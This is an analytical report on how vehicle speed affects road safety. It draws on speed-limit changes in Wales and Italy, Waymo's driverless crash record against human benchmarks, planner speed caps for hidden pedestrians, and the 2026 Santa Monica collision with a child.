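On 17 September 2023, the default limit on most residential and busy pedestrian streets in Wales fell from 30 to 20 mph. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compares crash records in Wales with those in England and Scotland, where local authorities decide whether to lower limits. The Welsh parliament's researchers combined data for 20 and 30 mph roads to follow the same streets before and after the change. The table shows changes in 12-month averages between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024.

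| 20 and 30 mph roads | Wales | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury collisions | −22.5% | −4.7% | +1.5% |
| All casualties | −23.8% | −5.2% | +3.1% |
| Killed or seriously injured | −11.0% | +0.3% | +8.0% |

Collisions in Wales fell by about 19% relative to England. *Wales 20mph* (2025), by 20's Plenty for Us, which campaigns for lower limits, puts the drop in mean speed at 2.4 mph (3.9 km/h). For that drop, the exponential model predicts 21% fewer injury crashes with the 2019 coefficient, close to the observed fall, and 12% fewer with Elvik's older coefficient of 0.034. Other monitoring, reported in the European Transport Safety Council's *Wales' first full year of 20 mph default limits* (2025), also found that speeds fell across 43 sites, although only 54% of vehicles were travelling at 24 mph or less by the winter of 2024–25.

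The models also predict that severe injuries will fall by more than minor ones, but in the Welsh data they fell by less. This is partly because in 2023 one police force, Dyfed-Powys, began using a list of specific injuries to classify severity. Forces that use this system record more injuries as serious. After adjusting for the change, deaths and serious injuries fell by 17.4%, which is still less than the fall in all casualties.

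Deaths alone are too few to settle the question. The Welsh Government counted 96 deaths on all roads in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. Official figures also don't show how much traffic uses roads with each speed limit, so we cannot rule out that some crashes moved to other roads along with the traffic. Casualties on other Welsh roads rose by 4.4% between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024.

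The effect on collisions seems to have lasted into 2025. Police recorded 1,469 collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads that year, 2% more than in 2024 but 22% fewer than in 2022.

The latest figures show a much larger fall, but the lower limit probably explains only part of it. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports a provisional 299 collisions on these roads between April and June 2026, down 37% from 477 in the same months of 2023. By the second quarter of 2025, collisions on these roads had fallen only about 20% since 2023. The Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* shows that they then fell 22% in a year, when the default limit did not change and collisions on all Welsh roads fell by 19%.

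### Lower limits in Bologna and Milan

Bologna introduced a 30 km/h limit on most of its streets in January 2024. Espansione TV (2024) compares the first six months with the average for the same period in 2022 and 2023:

| | Before | First half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1,456 | 1,299 |
| People injured | 1,241 | 1,096 |
| People in critical condition | 6 | 10 |
| Deaths | 7.5 | 5 |

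Crashes fell by 11%. Deaths and critical injuries were so few that the change in either could be due to chance. Crashes involving pedestrians fell by 8%, which doesn't support the idea that slower traffic increases pedestrian collisions. Crashes involving cyclists rose by 14%, but counters on monitored streets recorded 12% more bicycles, so the risk per cyclist hardly changed.

Ambulance records more closely resemble the pattern in the 2018 game. The city's own *Bologna30 primi sei mesi* (2024) reports that life-threatening cases from road crashes fell by 37.8% compared with 2023, while the least urgent cases rose by 19%. Slower traffic could have made some crashes less severe, and the extra cyclists could have increased the number of minor falls. Police recorded fewer injuries overall, so the rise in the least urgent cases does not show that lower speeds caused more crashes.

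*In Bologna, a 30 km/h limit is reducing road accidents* (Domus, 2025) reported that after a full year of the limit, the city had fewer crashes, except those involving bicycles, and no pedestrian deaths for the first time in decades.

The evidence for 2025 is less clear. A presentation published by Regione Piemonte, another Italian region, reports that deaths fell 33% and injuries fell 5% in the first half of the year. An article from the newspaper *Il Resto del Carlino*, republished as Zazoom's *Le false bici* (2026), reports that both rose in official data for the same six months. The two may use different baselines, since the first half of 2025 could be worse than the same period in 2024 but still better than in the years before the new limit.

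Traffic volume also affects the number of injuries. In the Piedmont presentation, crashes with injuries fell by 7.7% while motor traffic fell by 8%, so injury crashes per vehicle barely changed. There were also 19% more bicycles. Persuading people to drive less may prevent injuries, but this is partly because there is less traffic, and slowing each car would not by itself have the same benefit.

A lower limit may not slow traffic. *Street design and driving behavior* (2025) measured speeds in two areas of Milan before and after the limit fell from 50 to 30 km/h. Mean speed went from 23.3 to 22.7 km/h in one and from 25.5 to 25.7 km/h in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Most drivers were already below the new limit, so any later change in crashes there would be weak evidence about the effect of speed.

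### When vehicles travel at different speeds

AVs that keep to the speed limit may drive more slowly than the drivers around them. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, found that crashes are more common where speeds vary more, but that the evidence was not good enough to express the relationship as a formula. Some researchers have argued that variation in speed causes crashes and that average speed does not matter.

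Elvik (2019), in *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries*, offers another explanation. On Norwegian roads with an 80 km/h limit, speeds roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 76.1 km/h and a standard deviation of about 7.2 km/h. If the death rate rises exponentially with a vehicle's own speed, the fastest drivers add more deaths than the slowest ones avoid. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average death rate is

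death rate at the mean speed × e^(β²σ²/2)

With β at 0.08, the multiplier is 1.18, so making everyone drive at the mean speed would cut deaths by about 15%, as much as slowing all traffic by 2 km/h. This benefit comes entirely from slowing the fast drivers, because speeding up the slow ones adds deaths.

Slowing the fastest drivers therefore prevents more deaths than slowing everyone equally for the same fall in average speed. In one of Elvik's examples, cameras slow the fastest drivers by about 10 km/h and leave most of the slower half alone. The speeds in the example imply that the average falls by 3 km/h, which would mean 21% fewer deaths if everyone slowed equally. Adding up the risk at each speed gives 29% fewer deaths. By the same reasoning, an AV that replaces a habitual speeder prevents more deaths than one that replaces an average driver.

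AVs could make speeds more varied and still reduce deaths. If they replaced a tenth of the Norwegian traffic and all drove at 56 km/h, about 20 km/h below the mean, the standard deviation of speeds would rise from 7.2 to 9.1 km/h, but deaths would fall by 8% according to Elvik's method.

That calculation assumes that each vehicle's risk depends only on its own speed, so it leaves out drivers who overtake a slow AV dangerously or run into the back of it. The benefit would disappear if AVs raised the death rate among all the other vehicles by about 9%. An increase that large is conceivable on a two-lane rural road with frequent overtaking, but drivers would have less reason to overtake on a city street where AVs drive only a few km/h below the average.

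Some American data suggest that setting a limit far below the usual speed can increase injury crashes. In the studies that Elvik and colleagues collected, the limit was cut from 80 to 72 km/h on one group of roads, and injury crashes fell by 39%. On another group, the limit fell from 83 to 67 km/h and mean speed from 93 to 87 km/h, but injury crashes rose by 45%. This may have happened because some drivers obeyed the second limit and many did not, which would have widened the differences in speed. The published averages do not show whether those differences widened, and the second group covered less than 5 km of road.

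### What changed besides speed

No real change in traffic affects speed alone, but some come much closer than others.

| Change | Other things that changed |
|---|---|
| Swedish limit cut, 1979 | Possibly the amount of traffic, since the aim was to save energy |
| Lower limit in Wales | How one police force recorded injuries, and possibly which roads people used |
| Lower limit in Bologna | Fewer cars and more bicycles |
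| United States, 2020 | Less traffic, a different mix of drivers, more drink-driving, less seat belt use, and possibly less complete crash records |
| Congestion | More vehicles, closer together |
| Roundabouts | The layout of the junction and the angle of impact |

When a company reprograms its AVs to drive more slowly, the road and the number of people using it stay the same, at least at first. Changes in speed limits are therefore a better guide to the effect than the American figures for 2020. They are still an imperfect guide, because a new limit slows most of the traffic at once, while one company's AVs would be driving more slowly than the traffic around them.

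## The crash records of driverless cars

One fleet of driverless taxis has now driven far enough for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

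| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Three serious crashes are too few for a precise rate, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

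Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with 93 expected. The seven probably include the collision with a child in Santa Monica. The crossing game predicts that people will step out more readily in front of a car they expect to stop. If people did this with Waymo's cars, the cars still avoided enough collisions to keep injury crashes below the expected number. Waymo does not publish how often people cross in front of its cars, so its crash record cannot show whether pedestrians have become more willing to step out.

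### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven.

In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The higher figure corresponds to a driver's chance of being in a crash. Comparing a driverless fleet's crash rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

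The benchmark also has to allow for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone go unreported. Waymo therefore counts every 68 reported injury crashes as 100. It does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

Finally, Waymo adjusts for location, because people crash more often in busy districts. It weights the human crash rate in each small area by the number of miles its cars drive there, a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues. In San Francisco, early testing took place in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. After the commercial launch, human drivers in the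 areas Waymo used crashed over 30% more often than the county average. An unadjusted comparison would have overstated the cars' safety at first and understated it later.

### An independent comparison

All these researchers work for Waymo, although the company publishes the data others need to check its results. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for IIHS, the insurer-funded research body. They read the crash reports that American operators sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

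The answer was yes or maybe for 159 of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as the reduction Waymo reports.

The two sources agree even though both the Waymo rate and the human rate are about 2.5 times as high in the company's figures as in the IIHS study. Waymo counts minor injuries that the IIHS researchers thought nobody would report, but it also adjusts the human rate upward for under-reporting and for busy districts. In the comparison least favourable to Waymo, which sets all the injury crashes on its page against only the police-reported human ones in the IIHS study, its rate would still be 55% lower than the human rate. The two sources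 cover different periods, so this comparison is a stress test rather than an estimate.

The choice of benchmark area matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and 76% fewer injury crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland, as its benchmark, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself.

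The IIHS method also depends on reports that the companies write. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report. If that share applied to Waymo's driverless cars and all of those crashes were counted, Waymo's overall crash rate would still be about 44% lower than human drivers' rate.

The IIHS data contain only one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. The evidence that its cars rarely injure pedestrians therefore comes mostly from the company's own comparison.

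Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate. If that ratio held for injury crashes, such drivers would have had about 683 over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo's 183 would still be 73% fewer.

Waymo's use of newer cars explains little of the difference. Waymo cites an insurance study, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that covered 25 million miles. In that study, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

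### The share of injury crashes that are serious

About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious (3 of 183), compared with 5.7% for human drivers (58 of 1,024). The human share is too low, because Waymo corrects the total number of human injury crashes for under-reporting but not the number of serious ones. Without the correction, human drivers would have about 696 injury crashes, 8.3% of them serious.

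The true figure is probably closer to 8%, because police also miss some serious injuries. Scanlon and colleagues note that police reports in San Francisco left out 28% of the severely injured pedestrians and 39% of the severely injured vehicle occupants who appeared in hospital records.

Serious crashes fell by a factor of about 19, because there were fewer injury crashes and a smaller share of them were serious. Injury crashes fell by a factor of 5.6 and the serious share by a factor of 3.5 with the correction for under-reporting, or by 3.8 and 5.1 without it. In the 2018 game, by contrast, collisions fell but the share that were fatal rose.

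Part of the lower share comes from empty cars. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's police-reportable driverless crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using reports from all American operators. Among driverless crashes above a severity threshold, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. The figure was 44% for AVs with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes.

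Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside the car. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, no more than injury crashes did, which suggests that the impacts themselves were not much gentler. Waymo may also be missing some serious crashes, because it counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the injury, and it cannot always obtain the report.

### Rear-end crashes

The table shows injury crashes by type. A secondary crash is one in which the car became involved only after the first impact.

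| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes had the smallest reduction of these types. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. All other injury crashes combined were reduced by 89%.

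In most of these crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind. Teoh and colleagues found 13 police-reportable two-vehicle crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from behind and two in which it hit the vehicle in front. Jang found that driverless cars from all companies were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. Without the largest operator, the ratio was about seven to one, though with a wide margin of error.

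Jang used a language model to classify the reports by crash type, but used the operators' coded entries to determine which vehicle hit the other. The model had identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which, according to those entries, the AV hit the other vehicle, apparently because it relied on the companies' descriptions of events.

A car that drives more slowly than the traffic or brakes unexpectedly could be rear-ended more often. In the IIHS study, human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended each other, although the confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

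### Why raw collision counts mislead

Until June 2025, American operators had to report any contact that caused or might have caused damage. One reported case was a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, and an impact that small usually leaves only a dent or a scratch.

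Human drivers have many contacts like this too, but few appear in official statistics. Cruise, a former driverless taxi company, published a benchmark based on 5.6 million miles by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. The benchmark crash rate was 64.9 per million miles, about 16 times the police-reported human rate in the IIHS study. The difficulty of driving in San Francisco explains part of that gap. But an AV that drove exactly like a human would still seem far more dangerous if its complete crash record were compared with police-reported human crashes.

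Excluding minor crashes can introduce errors. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the AV was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies send a tow truck whenever a car cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, the share of AV crashes that happened while backing up was ten times the human share. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes qualified as serious.

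A growing fleet can also have more collisions each month even if it has fewer per mile. The number of collisions is therefore a poor guide to an AV's safety without the number of miles driven and some measure of harm.

### Other companies' fleets

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates without their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out.

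The IIHS study compares the kinds of crashes the companies reported. Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 53 crashes, and ten of them (19%) were or might have been police-reportable. The share was about the same for Waymo, at 18%, but higher for Cruise, at 35% (50 of 141). These shares do not show which fleet was safest.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using mileage that Waymo and Cruise had given to California regulators. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. This evidence is early and covers only about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle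 had thrown into its path.

Tesla has published crash rates for its driver-assistance systems, which are not driverless. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that researchers have to rely on such voluntary figures because police records do not show whether the system was on. Baidu runs its robotaxis mainly in China, outside the American reporting rules, so none of these comparisons includes those vehicles.

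### What the record cannot show about speed

Waymo's cars obey speed limits, but they differ from human-driven cars in many other ways, such as having no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. No one has published a comparison of slower and faster versions of the same software on the same streets, so the crash record does not isolate the effect of speed.

Campolettano and colleagues applied Elvik's exponential formula to the speeds they had measured in Phoenix and San Francisco. They estimated that full compliance with speed limits would reduce serious injuries by 18% to 30%, depending on the road. Waymo's 95% reduction is much larger, so most of it probably comes from something other than obeying the speed limit.

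The IIHS study found that crashes at higher speeds were more often serious enough to report to the police. The share was 14% when the AV was stationary, about 25% at 1 to 10 mph, 43% at 11 to 44 mph and 55% at 45 mph or more. These figures fit the evidence that speed makes crashes more harmful, but they do not show whether speed makes crashes more frequent, because Waymo does not publish how many miles its cars drive at each speed.

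Waymo's cars may also use slower streets than most drivers do. Nearly half of their police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. However, the human records often lack a speed limit, and crash locations do not show where cars drove without crashing. If Waymo's cars do use slower streets, some of their advantage over the IIHS benchmark comes from the roads they use. Waymo's own benchmark should remove part of this effect by weighting the areas where its cars drive.

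The results do not extend to freeways. Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers' fatal crash rates were 1.2 to 5.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the city. Analysts also caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 22 times per billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in fatal crashes about six times over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

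Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of its confirmed crashes were fatal. If all three were, the difference from human drivers could easily be due to chance, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

Scanlon and colleagues calculated how many miles a freeway comparison would need. The standard formula, which reproduces their results closely, is

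miles needed = (1.96√h + 0.84√a)² / (h − a)²

Here h is the human rate of fatal crashes per mile and a is the AV's rate. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table applies the formula to the IIHS rate of 22 per billion miles.

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 5.2 billion |
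| 50% | 1.2 billion |
| 75% | 460 million |
| 90% | 280 million |

A larger improvement takes fewer miles to demonstrate because it is easier to distinguish from chance. Waymo (2026) said in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, they would reach 460 million miles in spring 2027, 1.2 billion in late 2030 and 5.2 billion in about 2050, or sooner if the fleet grows.

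The fatal crash rate of human drivers depends heavily on where and when they drive. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) found a 7.5-fold difference between Memphis and Boston. Driving on weekend nights was 6.2 times as risky as driving in the weekday daytime. The choice of benchmark alone could make an AV company's cars appear to prevent many deaths or cause many.

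Simulation can provide earlier evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The test shows how the software would handle the situations in known fatal crashes, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that AVs might cause.

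### Collisions as a substitute for deaths

Collisions accumulate much faster than deaths, so companies and regulators have a reason to judge safety by collisions. But the most common types of crash are not the ones that cause most deaths. On the freeways that *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* covers, front-to-rear crashes made up 45% to 53% of police-reported crashes but 9% to 23% of fatal ones. Pedestrian crashes made up at most 1% of police-reported crashes but 9% to 21% of fatal ones.

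Suppose a software update halved Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes from 88 to 44 but doubled its pedestrian injury crashes from 7 to 14. Total injury crashes would fall 20%, from 183 to 146, but deaths would rise if a pedestrian crash were more than about six times as likely to be fatal as a front-to-rear one. On freeways, the shares above imply that police-reported pedestrian crashes are at least 17 times as likely to be fatal. The ratio may be different on city streets, where speeds are lower. A company that looked only at total injury crashes could therefore miss an increase in deaths.

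The breakdown by crash type is therefore better evidence about deaths than the total. The main types of fatal crash on surface streets involve pedestrians, single vehicles, or vehicles meeting at intersections. Waymo's injury crashes of these types fell by 93% to 97%, so a large reduction in deaths is likely, though its record is not yet enough to confirm one.

Crashes involving serious injury or death are a better substitute for fatal crashes than all collisions are. Human drivers have roughly ten of them for every fatal crash, so a difference shows up sooner than it does in fatal crashes alone. But this measure would not show a change that turned serious injuries into deaths, because it includes both in the same category.

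## Choosing how fast an autonomous vehicle drives

A designer can't determine the safest speed from Waymo's crash record, but stopping distances are a more direct guide where a parked vehicle hides a person until the last moment. Driving faster does not deter someone who runs out without looking, and it increases the distance the car needs to stop.

### A person ten metres ahead

The table shows the impact speed and the chance of death when a person steps into a car's path 10 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. It compares a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes take hold, which is plausible for an AV, with the 1.5 seconds that Michieli and Badia assume for human drivers. The impact speeds come from the stopping-distance formula, and the chances of death come from Rosén and Sander's curve, which covers people aged 15 or over.

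| Travel speed | Impact speed, 0.5 s delay | Chance of death | Impact speed, 1.5 s delay | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Stops in time | 0 | 10 km/h | 0.2% |
| 30 km/h | Stops in time | 0 | 30 km/h | 1.5% |
| 40 km/h | 28 km/h | 1.3% | 40 km/h | 3.6% |
| 50 km/h | 44 km/h | 5.1% | 50 km/h | 8.3% |

Driving faster makes a collision both more likely and more deadly. With the shorter delay, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops 0.9 metres short of the person, but one travelling at 40 km/h hits them at 28 km/h. Travelling another 10 km/h faster makes the collision four times as likely to kill them.

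With the longer delay, any car travelling faster than 24 km/h reaches the person before its brakes take hold. A car with that delay can stop in time from at most 19 km/h, compared with 32 km/h for the car with the shorter delay. An AV's quick reactions therefore let it travel about 13 km/h faster in this situation and still stop in time, but its maker can cancel that advantage by setting a higher speed. An AV travelling at 50 km/h would hit the person harder than a human driver travelling at 40 km/h.

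If people are equally likely to appear at any distance ahead, rather than always at 10 metres, the number a car hits is proportional to its stopping distance. With the 0.5-second delay, the stopping distance is 9.1 metres at 30 km/h and 20.7 metres at 50 km/h, so the faster car hits 2.3 times as many people. Averaging the chance of death over these distances gives about ten times as many deaths at 50 km/h. To cancel that increase, 90% fewer people would have to step out in front of the faster car, which is implausible for people who don't look.

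### Turning visible distance into a speed cap

A planner, the part of an AV's software that chooses its path and speed, can run the same calculation in reverse. It finds the nearest place ahead where someone could be hidden, such as the gap between two parked vans, and supposes that a person is about to step out. It then works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop. For a distance d to the hiding place, a braking rate b and a delay t, this is

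speed cap = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

The planner repeats the calculation many times a second, so the cap rises again once the car's sensors detect that the gap is empty. The table gives the cap for braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Distance to the hiding place | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay | 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 25 km/h | 20 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 m | 38 km/h | 32 km/h | 19 km/h |
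| 20 m | 55 km/h | 49 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 30 m | 69 km/h | 62 km/h | 45 km/h |

The cap also depends on the road surface. If rain cuts the braking rate to 4 metres per second squared, the cap falls from 32 to 26 km/h for a hiding place 10 metres away and a 0.5-second delay.

A long row of parked cars is harder to handle because there is nearly always a gap between them within a metre or two of the autonomous vehicle's front bumper. Applied literally, the formula would slow the vehicle almost to a halt. This is stricter than necessary, since a person who steps out right beside the bumper cannot get in front of the vehicle before it has passed.

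Suppose the car passes the row with a sideways clearance g, and a person comes out at speed s. The person needs a time of g/s to reach the car's path, during which a car at speed v covers a distance of v·g/s. Anyone who emerges closer than that might run into the side of the car, but the front will not hit them. The front can't hit anyone at all if the car's stopping distance is no longer than v·g/s, which means that

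v ≤ 2b(g/s − t)

With a 0.2-second delay and a child running at 3 metres per second, the limit rises from about 7 km/h if the car passes one metre from the parked row to 24 km/h if it passes two metres away. For an adult walking out at 1.4 metres per second, the limit at one metre is 26 km/h.

A taxi service is unlikely to have its cars pass every parked car at 7 km/h. At higher speeds, they will sometimes be unable to avoid a child who runs out, so the planner needs to estimate how likely a child is to run out. It should pass the same row of parked cars more slowly outside a school at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight.

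### Software that slows for what it cannot see

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes software that plans for expected traffic while always keeping an emergency stop available in case something worse is out of view. The software makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds and assumes it will need one such cycle before the car can brake fully.

The researchers simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden beyond it. One version of the planner could not stop in time once the vehicle came into view. Another version, which accounted for possible hidden objects, slowed before the crest and stopped safely. A drawback is that it also slowed when the road beyond the crest was empty. Unlike the stationary vehicle in this test, a hidden pedestrian can run into the road.

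*OnCue* (2026) compares planners in simulated tests where something blocks the car's view of pedestrians. The researchers sorted the tests by whether a car could avoid the collision by reacting or had to anticipate it. Three of the planners use the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following other vehicles. The table shows the share of tests that ended in a collision.

| Planner | 59 "reactive" tests | 16 "anticipatory" tests |
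|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28.8% | 87.5% |
| Allows for hidden people | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| Conservative | 0% | 0% |
| PDM-Closed | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| LatentDriver | 57.6% | 50.0% |

The blocked view caused most of the basic planner's collisions in the reactive tests. With a full view, the planner collided in only about 5% of those tests. LatentDriver collided in about 56% even with a full view, so the blocked view was not its main problem.

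The conservative planner's perfect score partly reflects the timing of the tests. The pedestrians set off at fixed times, so a slow car could arrive after they had gone. When the car's approach triggered the pedestrian instead, the conservative planner collided in 3.4% of the reactive tests and 12.5% of the anticipatory ones. It collided in only two tests in each group, so the exact percentages mean little, but a fair test of a slow car has to ensure that the pedestrian is still there when the car arrives.

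The planner that allows for hidden people hit cyclists less often when its view was blocked. In 140 reactive tests with cyclists, it collided in 7.1% with a blocked view and about 18.5% with a full view, probably because it slows only where someone could be hidden. If so, the lower speed prevented more collisions than the better view did.

Selective slowing adds little travel time. Driving past 100 metres of parked cars takes 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 12 seconds at 30 km/h, and gentle braking and accelerating would add about one more second. A trip with ten such stretches would take about a minute longer. The delay is much greater if the planner treats every bush and parked car as equally dangerous, or if it slows the vehicle to walking pace each time.

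### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child it would probably have missed if it had been driving a few miles per hour slower. The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

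At about 8:30 a.m., the taxi dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were waiting in the opposite lane for the stop sign at the corner.

A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue on the side away from the taxi. She moved to the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

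A Waymo employee in Michigan who remotely assists the cars called 911. Police said the girl crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

NHTSA and the NTSB describe the SUV differently. NHTSA (2026), in the notice that opened its own investigation five days after the crash, wrote that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a line of traffic waiting at a stop sign. Software that looked for hidden people only behind parked vehicles would miss people hidden behind waiting traffic.

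Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed, so the following calculation relies on Waymo's figure. It also assumes a 0.2-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

During the delay, a car at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) covers 1.5 metres. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes another 3.6 metres, so the girl would have come into view about 5.1 metres ahead. A car travelling at about 16 mph or less could have stopped within that distance.

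This threshold depends little on the assumptions, staying between 15.9 and 16.3 mph for delays of up to half a second and braking rates of 5 to 9 metres per second squared. It would be closer to 17 mph if the impact speed was well under 6 mph. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had nearly cleared its right side, so a car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

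The table replays the encounter at other speeds. The second column uses the same 0.2-second delay, and the third uses 0.5 seconds.

| Travel speed | Impact speed, 0.2 s delay | Impact speed, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

An AV driving at the 25 mph speed limit would have hit the girl at about 21 mph, despite its fast reactions. A collision at that speed can seriously injure even an adult.

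### Whether 17 mph was cautious enough

Waymo presented the low impact speed as evidence of its cars' safety because, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. In the calculation above, a driver would hit her at that speed after a delay of about half a second, so Waymo's comparison assumes a human who reacts quickly. A driver who took 0.7 seconds or longer to react would have hit her before braking.

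Waymo (2022) calls this model NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and has "eyes on the conflict". The model sets a high standard for reactions because, as Waymo acknowledges, no human driver is so consistently attentive.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that reaction speed is only part of careful driving. The model measures what a driver does after the child becomes visible. A careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars outside a school, because a child appearing there at dropoff is an ordinary event.

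This disagreement depends on the speed assumed for the hypothetical human driver. Waymo's model driver starts at 17 mph, like the taxi. With the same half-second delay, a person who had already slowed to about 13.5 mph would have hit the girl at 6 mph, no harder than Waymo's car did. At 12.5 mph, the person would have stopped in time. Driving 4 or 5 mph more slowly can thus offset slower reactions, and would add only a second or two on a short stretch of street.

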